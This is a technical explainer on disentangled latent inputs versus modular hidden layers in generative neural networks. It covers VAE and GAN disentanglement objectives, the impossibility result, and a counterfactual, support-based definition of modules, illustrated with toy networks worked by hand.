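# Disentangled inputs and modular hidden layers in neural networks

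## What is the difference between disentangled inputs and modular hidden layers?

In machine learning, disentanglement means that separate parts of a neural network correspond to separate properties of the data, such as hair colour and head position in pictures of faces. Much of the research on it concerns the input variables of networks that generate pictures, and rather less concerns the values those networks compute in their hidden layers, between the input and the finished picture. Disentangled inputs do not guarantee modular hidden layers. Each input variable can change a single property of the picture even when every part of the hidden layers affects all the properties.

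### Layers, hidden variables and channels

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers, each made up of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The layers between input and output are called "hidden" because ordinary users don't see their values, but anyone with a copy of the network can read and overwrite them.

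A hidden variable is any value that the network computes between input and output. The size of the piece that counts as one variable is partly a matter of choice. Image networks, for example, mostly use convolutional layers, which group their neurons into channels. All the neurons in a channel apply the same small set of weights, each at a different position, so their activations form a two-dimensional map that roughly shows where a certain pattern occurs. A researcher may treat each neuron or each whole map as a hidden variable.

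Training adjusts a network's weights to minimise or maximise a quantity called the objective, such as the average difference between the network's output and the right answer. The training algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the objective, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it, and repeats this many thousands of times. The objective usually depends only on the output, so two networks with the same outputs get the same score, however different their hidden layers are. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull, but whose neurons build it up in radically different ways. One came from a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, and the other came from standard training.

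### Networks that generate images

*NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) describes a generative model as one that learns an estimate of an unknown distribution from a set of examples. Some generative models can compute the probability of a given picture, while others can only produce new pictures that look as if they came from the same source. A generative network for faces computes the colour of every pixel from a short list of numbers, called the latent inputs. The same list always gives the same face, and a fresh random list gives a new one. Nearly all the ways of colouring a grid of pixels look like static, so a good face generator has to keep its outputs within the very small fraction that look like faces.

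Two classic kinds of generative network recur in the experiments on disentanglement. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that train together. The encoder takes a picture and gives a probability distribution over the latent inputs that could have produced it. The decoder runs the other way, from latent inputs to picture. For a picture x and latent inputs z, training maximises

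E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild x from the z that the encoder proposes. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a simple distribution that the designer picks beforehand, in Kingma and Welling's own example a bell curve for each latent input, independent of the others. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's distribution departs from the simple one. Keeping it small means that a z drawn at random from p(z) should also give a sensible picture, so that after training the decoder can serve as a generator by itself. (The β-VAE, a method for disentangling latent inputs, puts an extra weight on this second term.)

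A generative adversarial network has no encoder. Its generator turns random latent inputs into pictures, and a second network, the discriminator, receives both these and real photographs and estimates how likely each is to be real. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to tell the two apart better, and the generator's weights to make the discriminator fail. In the ideal version of this game, described in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the system reaches equilibrium when the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every picture. Training actual neural networks is not guaranteed to reach this equilibrium.

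Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, which remove noise from a picture step by step. The two older kinds, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders, make the whole picture in one pass, which makes them easier to analyze. The adversarial objective scores only the finished pictures, while the variational objective also scores the distribution of the latent inputs. Neither has a term for the generator's hidden layers, so any order that appears there is a by-product.

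### One face generator, two kinds of order

A factor of variation is a property of the data that can change by itself, such as hair colour or horizontal position. The idea behind much of the research on disentanglement, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) summarise it in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, is that a few such factors generate real-world data and that an algorithm can recover them without labels. (They went on to dispute the second half.)

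Suppose a face generator has disentangled inputs, with one latent input for hair colour and another for pose. Increasing the first changes the hair from black through brown to blond without moving the head, and increasing the second turns the head without changing the hair colour. Changing either input could still change all sixty-four channels of a layer halfway through the network, so that layer would have no separate channels for hair and pose. The later layers combine the channels so that the side effects cancel and the right face comes out.

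A network small enough to work out by hand shows that there is nothing paradoxical in this. Let h stand for hair colour and p for pose, each with values from 0 to 3. The network has two hidden neurons, which compute

u = h + p and v = h − p,

and its output layer computes hair colour as (u + v)/2 and pose as (u − v)/2. With h = 2 and p = 1 the neurons have the values 3 and 1, and the output is hair 2, pose 1, as it should be. From outside, the network is faultless: adding one to h changes the hair by one and leaves the pose alone. But each hidden neuron depends on both factors. If someone overwrites u with 5 and leaves v at 1, the output becomes hair 3, pose 2, so both properties have moved. Overwriting can also go wrong in another way. With h = 3 and p = 0, v has the value 3, and setting u to 5 now gives hair 4, a colour that the network could never have produced from any permitted input.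 Which values of u make sense depends on v.

This kind of overwriting is called an intervention. The experimenter sets some hidden variables to chosen values and lets the rest of the network compute as before. A module is a group of hidden variables that an experimenter can change, whatever the values of the rest, and still get a valid output. In the toy network, u is not a module. Another network, whose neurons compute u = h and v = p and whose output layer copies them, has the same outputs, but its u and v are both modules.

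In the toy network, however, raising u and v by the same amount changes the hair and leaves the pose alone (going from 3 and 1 to 4 and 2 changes the output from hair 2, pose 1 to hair 3, pose 1). The hidden layer therefore has a direction that controls hair alone, but that direction doesn't correspond to a single neuron. Researchers picture a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A subspace is a set of directions in that space, which need not line up with the axes. According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), a single coordinate in a neural network typically represents a mixture of many features that a person would tell apart. Two additions undo the mixing in the toy network, but in a real network, with nonlinear functions at every layer, it is an open question whether any direction controls one feature alone.

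Besserve, Sun and Schölkopf (2018) named the two kinds of order in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*. Extrinsic, or input-side, disentanglement means that a change to one property of the output corresponds to a change in only one latent input, as with the face generator's controls. Intrinsic, or internal, disentanglement means that a change from one valid output to another corresponds to a change in only one group of variables in the hidden layers. The same three researchers had used the second term earlier that year in the title of a workshop paper, *Intrinsic disentanglement* (2018), and they published the later work with Mehrjou at the International Conference on Learning Representations in April 2020.

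Besserve and colleagues used optics to motivate the second notion, modular hidden layers. A real scene becomes an image through a limited set of physical mechanisms, each of which does its own job. A generator with disentangled latent inputs imitates the inputs of that process, since it has a number for the pose or the lighting, but it may not imitate the mechanisms. Besserve and colleagues asked whether a face generator encodes the eyes somewhere separately from the other features of the face. Answering that requires intervening inside the network, because varying the latent inputs cannot settle it.

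The question of whether hidden layers are modular also arises for networks that have no latent inputs to disentangle. A network that classifies photographs takes a photograph as input, so disentanglement can only concern its hidden layers. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the ideal as a network in which all information about lamps passes through one part and all information about aeroplanes through another. Standard networks don't guarantee this, and the information about any one concept may be scattered across a layer. A language model also has no latent inputs. It predicts text from a string of words, and the factors of interest are properties such as the tense or sentiment of a sentence.

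### Why separate parts matter

Interpretability research tries to explain what networks compute, in part so that people can check and correct them. This is far easier when the hidden layers have separate parts. If one group of channels handles only hair, a person can study that group alone. They can also replace its values with those from another picture, or remove it, and predict that the hair will change or disappear while the face stays the same. Disentangled inputs let a person ask for blond hair and get it, but they do not show how the network draws hair or which part to repair when it draws hair badly. They also do not help with changes that none of the inputs control.

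Kumar and colleagues describe how a lack of separation might look in an image generator. The neurons that change hair colour might also change the foliage in the background, perhaps with no way to control the two independently. They compare such a network to spaghetti code, in which everything depends on everything else, and contrast it with software in which each function is defined once and reused by other parts. Even a small fix to spaghetti code can break other parts of the program in ways that are hard to predict.

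Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known labels for four properties (active or passive voice, tense, sentiment and subject matter) and looked inside two small language models for features that tracked each one. The features did well by the usual statistical measures, and most were sensitive to a single property. But when the team altered the feature most closely tied to a property while the model was running, several other properties often shifted as well. A feature can therefore correlate with one property and still change several when altered, which is a good reason to define modules by the effects of changing them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that unless features can be changed independently, a person who steers a model in a familiar setting has little basis for predicting what the same steering will do in a new one.

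A network's internal organization matters even when its outputs are correct, as the mixed toy network's are, because anyone editing the network from the inside has to know what else the edit will change. This argument from interpretability doesn't depend on whether internal disorder harms the outputs. Kumar and colleagues suspect that in large models it eventually does, by making them worse at generalizing to material that the training data barely covers and at learning new things later. But they offer this as a hypothesis, and their main evidence comes from networks that each draw one small picture.

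Three questions follow. The first is whether methods that disentangle a network's inputs also make its hidden layers modular. They may not, since Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, found that later layers mixed two inputs that had started out perfectly separate. The second is how to define modularity in hidden layers precisely enough to test by intervention, and how close networks come to it after ordinary training. The third is what to do if ordinary training falls short. Besserve and colleagues thought that better modularity "may require specific learning objectives as well as appropriate choices of architectures", an architecture being the plan of layers and connections that the designer usually fixes before training. Researchers are still studying this question, and Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026),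 in *Are UFOs Real?*, report more regular hidden layers after adding a learned term to the objective. Whether to change the objective, the architecture or both depends on what each can force a hidden layer to do.

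## What do methods that disentangle the inputs constrain?

Most methods for disentangling a generator's latent inputs keep the usual architecture and add a term to the objective. Each term uses the latent inputs, the finished picture, or what a second network recovers from the picture, but not the values in the generator's hidden layers. This leaves the hidden layers largely unconstrained, because they can often be changed completely without affecting any output.

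### The β-VAE and total correlation

Higgins and colleagues introduced the β-VAE in 2017. It maximises the objective of an ordinary variational autoencoder with one extra number, β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

As before, the first term rewards good reconstruction and the KL term keeps the encoder's distribution close to p(z), a set of independent bell curves. An encoder that gave those same bell curves for every picture would make the KL term zero, but z would then carry no information about x and the decoder could not reconstruct it. Encoding information about the picture therefore increases the KL term, and raising β above one makes the penalty larger. The encoder then keeps less information, and the reconstruction gets worse. Burgess and colleagues, whose argument Locatello and colleagues summarise, expected a network with limited capacity to specialise in whichever factor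 of variation improves the reconstruction most. They therefore loosened the limit on capacity gradually during training, so that the encoder could learn one factor at a time.

Averaged over the data, the KL term splits into two parts:

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

I(x; z) is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing z reduces the uncertainty about x. The other part concerns q(z), the distribution of the latent inputs over the whole data set, and measures how far it departs from independent bell curves. A high β penalises both. Kim and Mnih objected in 2018 that penalising the mutual information is neither necessary nor desirable, and their FactorVAE goes back to β = 1 and adds a separate penalty on the total correlation,

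KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁)q(z₂)…q(z_d)),

which is zero exactly when the d latent inputs are independent of one another. Nobody can compute this directly for a large network, so FactorVAE estimates it. It shuffles the values of each latent input among the pictures, which destroys any dependence between them, and trains a classifier to tell the shuffled lists from the originals. The β-TCVAE, from the same year, penalises the same quantity with a different estimate.

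Requiring latent inputs to be independent is a strong constraint. Besserve and colleagues point out that skin colour and hair colour are correlated in real people. A generator with independent latent inputs can't reproduce this correlation if it gives each property its own input.

### InfoGAN

Generative adversarial networks have no encoder to penalise. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, started from the observation that "it is easy to construct perfect generative models with arbitrarily bad representations". Their method divides the generator's input into ordinary noise z and a short code c, which is meant to carry the interesting factors. A standard generator could ignore the code altogether, so they subtract a multiple of the mutual information between code and picture from the quantity that the generator minimises:

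V(D, G) − λ I(c; G(z, c)).

V is the objective of the usual adversarial game between the discriminator D and the generator G, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Calculating the mutual information exactly would require the probability of every code c given a picture x. An auxiliary network Q estimates that probability, and the average of log Q(c | x) plus the entropy of c gives a lower bound on the mutual information. Raising this bound trains the generator to produce pictures from which Q can recover the code.

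On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten values and two continuous codes. The bound for the ten-valued code soon reached about 2.30, the natural logarithm of ten and the highest value possible. Changing that code mostly changed which digit appeared. After matching each of its values to a digit, they could use the code to classify real digits with a 5% error rate. One continuous code rotated the digit and the other changed its width. When they trained an ordinary adversarial network alongside the same kind of auxiliary network, there was little mutual information between code and picture.

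Mutual information can't fully explain why each code captures one property, because scrambling the codes reversibly doesn't change how much information they carry about the picture. Something else in the set-up must favour this arrangement, perhaps the simple form that Chen and colleagues chose for Q.

### The impossibility theorem and the 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues proved that this kind of scrambling is possible for any generator with two or more independent latent inputs. Infinitely many other generators produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but each of their latent inputs is a mixture of all the original ones.

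Their construction is easiest to follow with two inputs, hair colour h and pose p, each drawn independently from a standard bell curve. Define

a = (h + p)/√2 and b = (h − p)/√2.

The joint distribution of h and p looks the same from every angle, so a and b are also independent and follow standard bell curves. A second generator could take a and b, compute h and p from them, and then run the original generator. It would produce the same pictures equally often, but changing a alone would change both hair and pose. For latent inputs with other distributions, Locatello and colleagues convert each input separately to a bell curve, rotate, and convert back. An algorithm that receives only the pictures cannot tell which generator produced them. Disentanglement without labels therefore needs inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others, and these have to suit the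 data.

In the same work's experiments, which date from 2018, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 small variational autoencoders with ten latent inputs. They combined six methods (including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE) with six penalty strengths, fifty random starting points and seven data sets, and scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of objective accounted for 37% of the variance in the scores, and objective and penalty strength together for 59%. The random starting point accounted for the rest. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings chosen on one data set and measure did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time on another data set and measure. The longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the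 measures do not always agree.

An encoder gives a bell curve for each latent input, and training uses random samples from these curves. In the study, stronger penalties made the samples less correlated across latent inputs, as intended. But the means of the curves, which researchers normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated. The clear exception was a method whose penalty applied to the means rather than the samples.

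### Causal and compositional methods

Later work supplies the missing preferences in several ways. Causal representation learning drops the demand for independence and supposes that the factors influence one another, as the position of a robot's shoulder influences that of its hand. The learner receives pictures from several environments, in each of which something has altered the process behind some of the factors. (The field calls these alterations interventions too, but they happen in the world that produces the data and not inside the network.)

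Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Block Disentanglement in CRL*, distinguish two guarantees a method may offer. Elementwise disentanglement means that each recovered variable is a reversible function of exactly one true factor. Block disentanglement means that a group of recovered variables is a reversible function of a group of true factors and does not depend on factors outside that group. In the general nonlinear case, earlier proofs of elementwise disentanglement required alterations that changed one factor at a time, cut it off from its causes and came in matched pairs. Acartürk and colleagues prove block disentanglement under weaker conditions. The method does not need to be told which factors each environment altered, but the altered factors must include all of their own direct causes, and the alterations together must be varied enough to span the whole group. In a simulated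 robot task that violated several other assumptions, the method retained much of the information about the altered group.

*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) uses more information, giving its variational autoencoder labels and a diagram of which factor causes which. Each factor has its own block of latent inputs. During training, the method changes one block, applies the consequences along the diagram, decodes the result into a picture and encodes that picture again. The objective penalises the model if the changed block does not come back with its new value, if the blocks it affects have not changed accordingly, or if the other blocks have changed. This trains the latent inputs to follow a known causal structure, but does not guarantee that the method can discover one from unlabelled pictures.

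*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) introduces a compositional objective that needs no labels or diagram. The method encodes two pictures, makes a new list of latent inputs by taking some from each, and decodes the mixture. One loss uses a frozen, pretrained diffusion model to measure how realistic the mixed picture looks, and a second penalises differences between the mixed list and the list obtained by encoding that picture again. The researcher chooses the mixing rule to suit the kind of factor they want to separate. A face has one hair colour, so an attribute's latent input must come from one picture or the other, while objects can be combined freely. By changing only this rule, Jung and colleagues separated attributes, objects, or both together, and on attributes they got the best results on DCI, one of the standard scores.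 The support for the method is experimental and depends on the assumption that any mixture the rule permits corresponds to a valid picture.

The theorem of Acartürk and colleagues is the strongest of these results. It relates the true factors to the variables that the learned map outputs. It does not constrain how the network computes those variables from the picture. The other two methods run the decoder on altered latent inputs, but they check only its outputs, not its internal workings.

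### Inserting a map and its inverse

Divide a generator at some hidden layer. The early part computes the hidden variables from the latent inputs, v = g₁(z), and the late part computes the picture from the hidden variables, x = g₂(v). Now choose any invertible map T, that is, any transformation of the hidden variables that a second transformation T⁻¹ can undo exactly. Replace the two parts by

v′ = T(g₁(z)) and x = g₂(T⁻¹(v′)).

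T⁻¹ cancels T, so each z still produces the same picture as before. But the hidden variables are now v′ instead of v, and T can be chosen so that each variable in v′ depends on every variable in v.

None of the objectives above changes in value. The reconstruction term depends on the decoder's output, while the KL and total-correlation terms depend on the encoder's distribution. InfoGAN's discriminator and auxiliary network receive the finished picture. Decoding a mixed list and encoding the result again also gives the same result as before. A version of the generator with a separate module for hair gets the same score as one with hair mixed into every channel. Besserve and colleagues class the β-VAE and InfoGAN as methods for extrinsic disentanglement, and the inserted inverse shows why this doesn't guarantee intrinsic disentanglement.

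The toy network with two hidden neurons is an example of this. In its modular version, u = h and v = p. If T replaces these two values with their sum and difference, the result is the mixed version, whose output layer has absorbed T⁻¹.

The argument is about which solutions an objective permits, and it requires an architecture that can compute the two rewritten parts. It doesn't cover which of those solutions gradient descent selects, or what trained networks do with inputs that are perfectly disentangled from the start.

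Linear layers, which only multiply and add, always meet the condition. The designer multiplies one layer's weight matrix by an invertible matrix Q and the next layer's by Q⁻¹. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the full set of best solutions for networks with two linear layers and found that the hidden layer can take almost any form. In one demonstration, they chose weights that placed items in a hierarchy as well as any other solution, while the items' hidden values traced the outline of an elephant.

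In these linear networks, a preference for small weights only partly determines the hidden layer. Among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the similarities between the hidden values of different items are fixed, but Braun and colleagues show that the hidden layer as a whole can still be rotated or reflected freely. A rotation can spread one neuron's role across all the neurons, so small weights alone don't give each neuron its own role. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to input noise doesn't either, and leaves even more freedom.

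The argument is also exact for normalizing flows, generators in which every layer is invertible, as long as the layers are flexible enough to absorb T. A flow can compute the probability of a picture directly. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, give the formula as

log p(x) = log p(z) − log |J|.

J is the Jacobian of the whole generator, a table of how much each output changes when each latent input changes slightly. |J| is the factor by which the generator stretches volume near a given latent input. T⁻¹ cancels any stretching that T adds, so the probability of every picture stays the same.

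### Networks with ReLU neurons

Most practical networks apply a nonlinear function at every layer, so the simple form of the argument does not directly apply to them. The most common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, rotating a layer's sums before ReLU gives different zeros from rotating its activations afterwards, and in general no change to the next layer's weights can compensate for the difference.

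Two changes to a ReLU layer always leave the network's output the same, provided the next layer's weights are adjusted to match. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) explains why. The neurons can be reordered if the next layer's weights are reordered in the same way. A neuron's incoming weights can also be multiplied by any positive number if its outgoing weights are divided by that number, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats networks that differ only in these two ways as equivalent. According to *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019), every architecture has some weight settings with no other exact symmetries, but other settings do have more, and randomly chosen weights have some chance of being one of these.

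The layer-by-layer symmetries of a ReLU network only reorder and rescale neurons, so they can't turn a modular hidden layer into a mixed one. If one neuron handles hair and another handles pose, they still do so after any reordering or rescaling. This limits the argument, because these symmetries alone give no reason to expect mixing.

The trouble comes from networks that compute the same function with quite different weights. The toy example shows how easily they arise. Neurons can also add a constant to their sums, so let the two hidden neurons compute

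u = ReLU(h + p) and v = ReLU(h − p + 3).

Hair colour and pose run from 0 to 3, so the sums u and v are never negative and ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output layer computes hair as (u + v − 3)/2 and pose as (u − v + 3)/2. This ReLU network is the same size as the modular one and gives the same output for every permitted input, but both of its hidden neurons mix hair and pose. In larger networks, as long as the inputs stay within bounds, a designer can add a layer that mixes all the activations and adds constants big enough to keep every sum positive, then have the next layer undo the mixing. Because this requires an extra layer, it shows that a network with spare capacity can mix its activations without changing its output, but not that every network of a fixed size has an equivalent with mixed neurons.

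Braun and colleagues tried something similar on a trained ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified MNIST digits. They adjusted the weights until the activations for 1,024 training pictures, laid out as a grid, resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to give every training picture the same label as before. This requirement is weaker than keeping the function identical, because the probabilities behind the labels could change. But an objective that scored only the labels would have given both networks the same score. They also changed the hidden layer while preserving the function exactly, for example by duplicating neurons and halving the outgoing weights of each copy, or by adding neurons with no outgoing weights.

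### Why variational autoencoders favour orthogonal columns

The best evidence that input-side methods constrain more of the generator than its inputs comes from studies of the variational autoencoder. The successes of the β-VAE would be hard to understand if the autoencoder's objective were unaffected by rotations of the latent inputs. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) traced these successes to a shortcut that they assume designers adopted mainly for ease of computation. The random noise that the encoder adds to each latent input is uncorrelated with the noise it adds to the others.

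They explain the effect with a linear decoder that has two latent inputs, x and y, and three outputs:

4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y.

The Jacobian of this decoder has one column for each latent input. The column for x is (4, −3, 5), with squared length 50, and the column for y is (1, 1, −1), with squared length 3. The expected error is therefore 50 times the variance of x's noise plus 3 times the variance of y's. The KL term penalises precision, which in effect limits how much the encoder can use across the two inputs. The encoder does best to give most of the precision to x, which brings the error down to 24.5 in suitable units. After a 45-degree rotation of the latent inputs, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, so favouring either input gains little, and the lowest error under the same limit is 52.4. Without noise, the rotated decoder would reconstruct just as well as the original.

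In general, the lowest error depends on the product of the column lengths. Rotating the latent inputs changes these lengths but not the volume the columns span, and for a given volume the product is smallest when the columns are orthogonal (at right angles). Rolínek and colleagues prove that this also holds for nonlinear decoders, in a simplified version of the training problem. When the columns are orthogonal, small changes to different latent inputs change the picture in perpendicular directions, which is a reasonable stand-in for changing different properties.

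They also tested the explanation by removing the shortcut. On dSprites, a data set of simple shapes, they measured how far each decoder's Jacobian was from having orthogonal columns, where zero is ideal. The β-VAE averaged 0.76. A β-VAE whose encoder could correlate its noise averaged 1.73, little better than a random decoder's 1.86, and the disentanglement score fell from 0.33 to 0.12. This is good evidence that the form of the noise brings the columns closer to orthogonal and improves disentanglement, although 0.33 is still a low score on a scale from zero to one.

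Reizinger and colleagues derived a more exact result. As the decoder's own output noise shrinks towards zero, the objective of a variational autoencoder with the best possible encoder approaches

log p(x) − (Σₖ log ‖Jₖ‖ − log |J|),

where ‖Jₖ‖ is the length of the Jacobian's k-th column. The bracket is zero when the columns are orthogonal and positive otherwise, so it acts as a penalty on top of the ordinary probability of the data. The proof assumes an invertible decoder with as many latent inputs as outputs, whereas variational autoencoders usually have fewer latent inputs than outputs. In their experiments the prediction held up reasonably well outside those conditions. A plain variational autoencoder trained on pictures of simple shapes recovered position, colour and size, with correlations between 0.93 and 1.00 with the true factors. Recovery got worse on synthetic data when they altered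 the process behind the data so that its own Jacobian no longer had orthogonal columns. This fits the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, since the objective has a built-in preference and the preference has to suit the data.

The variational objective therefore constrains more about the decoder than the distribution of its pictures. But J is the Jacobian of the whole decoder, from latent inputs to picture. By the chain rule, it is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so if T and T⁻¹ are inserted between two layers, their Jacobians cancel. The columns of J stay exactly as orthogonal as before, however the hidden variables have changed. In the mixed toy network, the columns of J are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are orthogonal.

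Applying the same penalty to every layer would not separate the neurons either. The hidden layer of the mixed toy network computes h + p and h − p, so its Jacobian has the columns (1, 1) and (1, −1). These columns are also orthogonal, so the layer would incur no penalty even though both neurons mix hair and pose.

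## What would a causal definition of internal disentanglement require?

A network's outputs and the slopes of its decoder don't determine how its computation is divided among its neurons, so a definition of internal disentanglement has to refer to the hidden layers. Besserve and colleagues base their definition on whether the unaltered network could also have produced the image that results from an intervention. The definition is precise enough to check by hand in small cases, and some of those cases expose its weaknesses.

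### The network as a causal model

In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, a structural causal model is a list of equations, each of which computes one variable from its direct causes. An intervention replaces some of the equations with chosen values and keeps the others. Researchers in medicine or economics have to infer the equations from data, whereas a neural network's equations can be read from its program.

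Besserve and colleagues treat a generator as a model of this kind. Each latent input, z₁ to z_K, ranges over an interval, and all combinations of values are possible. Continuous equations then determine the hidden variables and the picture, with no further randomness. The researcher picks a set of hidden variables v through which the latent inputs affect the picture, with no other route from inputs to picture. These are usually the channels of one layer, but one layer is not enough if the generator also feeds its latent inputs directly to later layers. The computation then splits into the two steps used earlier, v = g₁(z) and x = g₂(v).

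The network's range is the set of pictures it can produce. The support of the layer is the set of combinations of hidden values that occur in it when the network produces those pictures. The support is usually a tiny part of the space of values the layer could hold. With a hundred latent inputs, it is at most a hundred-dimensional surface in a space that may have thousands of dimensions.

### From interventions to modules

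Let E be a group of hidden variables and h a set of values to assign to them. The counterfactual mapping is computed by finding the latent inputs that produced a picture and running the network on them again with E overwritten by h. The result is the picture as it would have been if E had had the values h and everything else had stayed the same. The mapping is faithful if it turns every picture in the network's range into a picture in that range.

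Intrinsic disentanglement is a property of a transformation T of pictures, such as turning any hair blond. T must never leave the network's range, and there must be a matching transformation T′ of the hidden variables that alters only the group E, so that

T(g₂(v)) = g₂(T′(v))

for every v in the support. Changing the finished picture then gives the same result as changing E and computing the picture from there.

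Proposition 1 of Besserve and colleagues states that the counterfactual mapping of an intervention on E is faithful exactly when it is intrinsically disentangled with respect to E. For interventions, disentanglement therefore requires only that the mapping always give a valid picture. Disentanglement implies faithfulness because a disentangled transformation never leaves the range. Conversely, an intervention on E replaces E with h and keeps the rest of the layer, so it already has the form that T′ needs, and faithfulness guarantees that the pictures are valid.

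The proposition also guarantees that setting E to a value h is faithful if E takes that value in normal use and no latent input influences both E and the rest of the layer (the two have no common latent ancestor). One set of latent inputs then determines E, and a separate set determines the rest. Because latent inputs combine freely, a person can choose the first set to give E the value h and leave the second set unchanged. With these inputs, the unaltered network produces exactly the picture that the intervention produced.

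The argument works because every value of E can occur alongside every value of the rest, and Besserve and colleagues make this their definition of a module. The group E is modular when

support of the layer = (support of E) × (support of the rest).

The sign × means the Cartesian product, the set of all pairs with one member from each side. By Proposition 2, any transformation of a modular group that stays within the group's own support is intrinsically disentangled. This is because the new value of E and the old value of the rest of the layer are each possible, so the pair is in the product and therefore in the layer's support. Some list of latent inputs therefore produces it, so the picture is valid.

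### Two networks worked by hand

The mixed toy network from earlier, with its inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1, computes

v₁ = z₁ + z₂ and v₂ = z₁ − z₂,

and its output is ((v₁ + v₂)/2, (v₁ − v₂)/2), which equals (z₁, z₂). Its inputs are perfectly disentangled. The hidden variable v₁ runs from 0 to 2 and v₂ from −1 to 1, and if either were a module, every pair of values in that rectangle would have to occur. But v₁ = 2 occurs only for the input (1, 1), and v₂ = 1 only for the input (1, 0). A hybrid that combines them gives the output (1.5, 0.5), which the network can't produce from any permitted input. Neither hidden variable is a module.

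The pairs that do occur fill a diamond with half the area of the rectangle. But if the inputs are independent and uniform, five in six random hybrids with v₁ and v₂ from separate runs are valid. This is because values near the middle of each range are the most common and are compatible with the most values of the other variable. Someone who tried only a few hybrids could easily miss the problem. The correlation between v₁ and v₂ would not reveal it either, because it is exactly zero.

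The second network, which can go by the name of the power network, computes

v₁ = z₁ and v₂ = z₂^(1 + z₁),

and its output is simply (v₁, v₂). When z₁ is 0, v₂ equals z₂ and averages one half. When z₁ is 1, v₂ is the square of z₂ and averages one third. The hidden variables are therefore statistically dependent, as knowing one helps to predict the other. Yet v₂ can take any value from 0 to 1 whatever z₁ is, so the support is a full square and both variables are modules. For example, the input (0, 0.5) gives the hidden values (0, 0.5), and the input (1, 0.5) gives (1, 0.25). A hybrid with v₁ from the second run and v₂ from the first has the output (1, 0.5). The unaltered network produces the same output from the input (1, 0.707).

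In the power network, z₁ influences both hidden variables, so a group can be a module even when it shares a latent ancestor with the rest of the layer. Raising z₁ also changes both outputs, so the inputs are not disentangled. Modules can therefore exist without input-side disentanglement, the reverse of the mixed network's case.

### Support instead of statistical independence

This emphasis on support lets a generator reproduce the correlation between skin colour and hair colour and still have a module for each. In *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, Wang and Jordan (2021) later arrived at the same condition for latent variables, starting from factors that do not affect one another but may share a cause. They plotted the shape, scale and orientation of the figures in dSprites against each other in pairs. The points filled rectangles, even in a subset of the data where the factors were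 correlated. After they mixed the factors with nonlinear functions, the points no longer filled rectangles.

In *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022), Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of cows, which usually stand on grass, and camels, which usually stand on sand. A cow on sand is unlikely but possible, so the support of animal and ground is still a product, although the two factors are dependent. Roth and colleagues turned this into a training penalty, the Hausdorff distance, which here is the greatest distance from any point of the product to the nearest point of the actual support. For the mixed toy network it is about 0.71, reached at the impossible pair (2, 1). With many factors, no data set contains every combination, so they require only that each pair of factors fill its rectangle. They apply the penalty to the encoder's output,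 but the same distance could measure how far a decoder's hidden layer is from being modular.

Besserve and colleagues' definition has no such scale, which makes it fragile. If the inputs of the mixed network follow standard normal distributions, which have no upper or lower limit, every pair (v₁, v₂) occurs for some input, so both hidden variables count as modules. If each input is instead restricted to values between −3 and 3, which keeps more than 99% of the probability, the possible pairs form a diamond again and neither variable is a module, although only about one hybrid in two hundred falls outside the permitted range. Besserve and colleagues suggest a restriction of this kind for variational autoencoders, so that their theorems apply. Whether the same weights count as modular can therefore depend on a cut-off chosen for mathematical convenience. In the abstract of the published version,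 Besserve and colleagues report modularity "to a certain degree", a phrase that is meaningful only with a measure like the Hausdorff distance or the share of hybrids that fail.

### Which neurons belong together

The definition tests a group that someone has already chosen. The whole layer always passes, so testing it is uninformative, and a layer of 64 channels can be split in two in about nine quintillion ways, too many to test one by one. Besserve and colleagues regard the need for a grouping as an insight, because neurons may be so closely tied that it makes sense to change them only as a set.

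A network that stores one input twice shows what they mean. Let

v₁ = z₁, v₂ = z₂ and v₃ = z₁,

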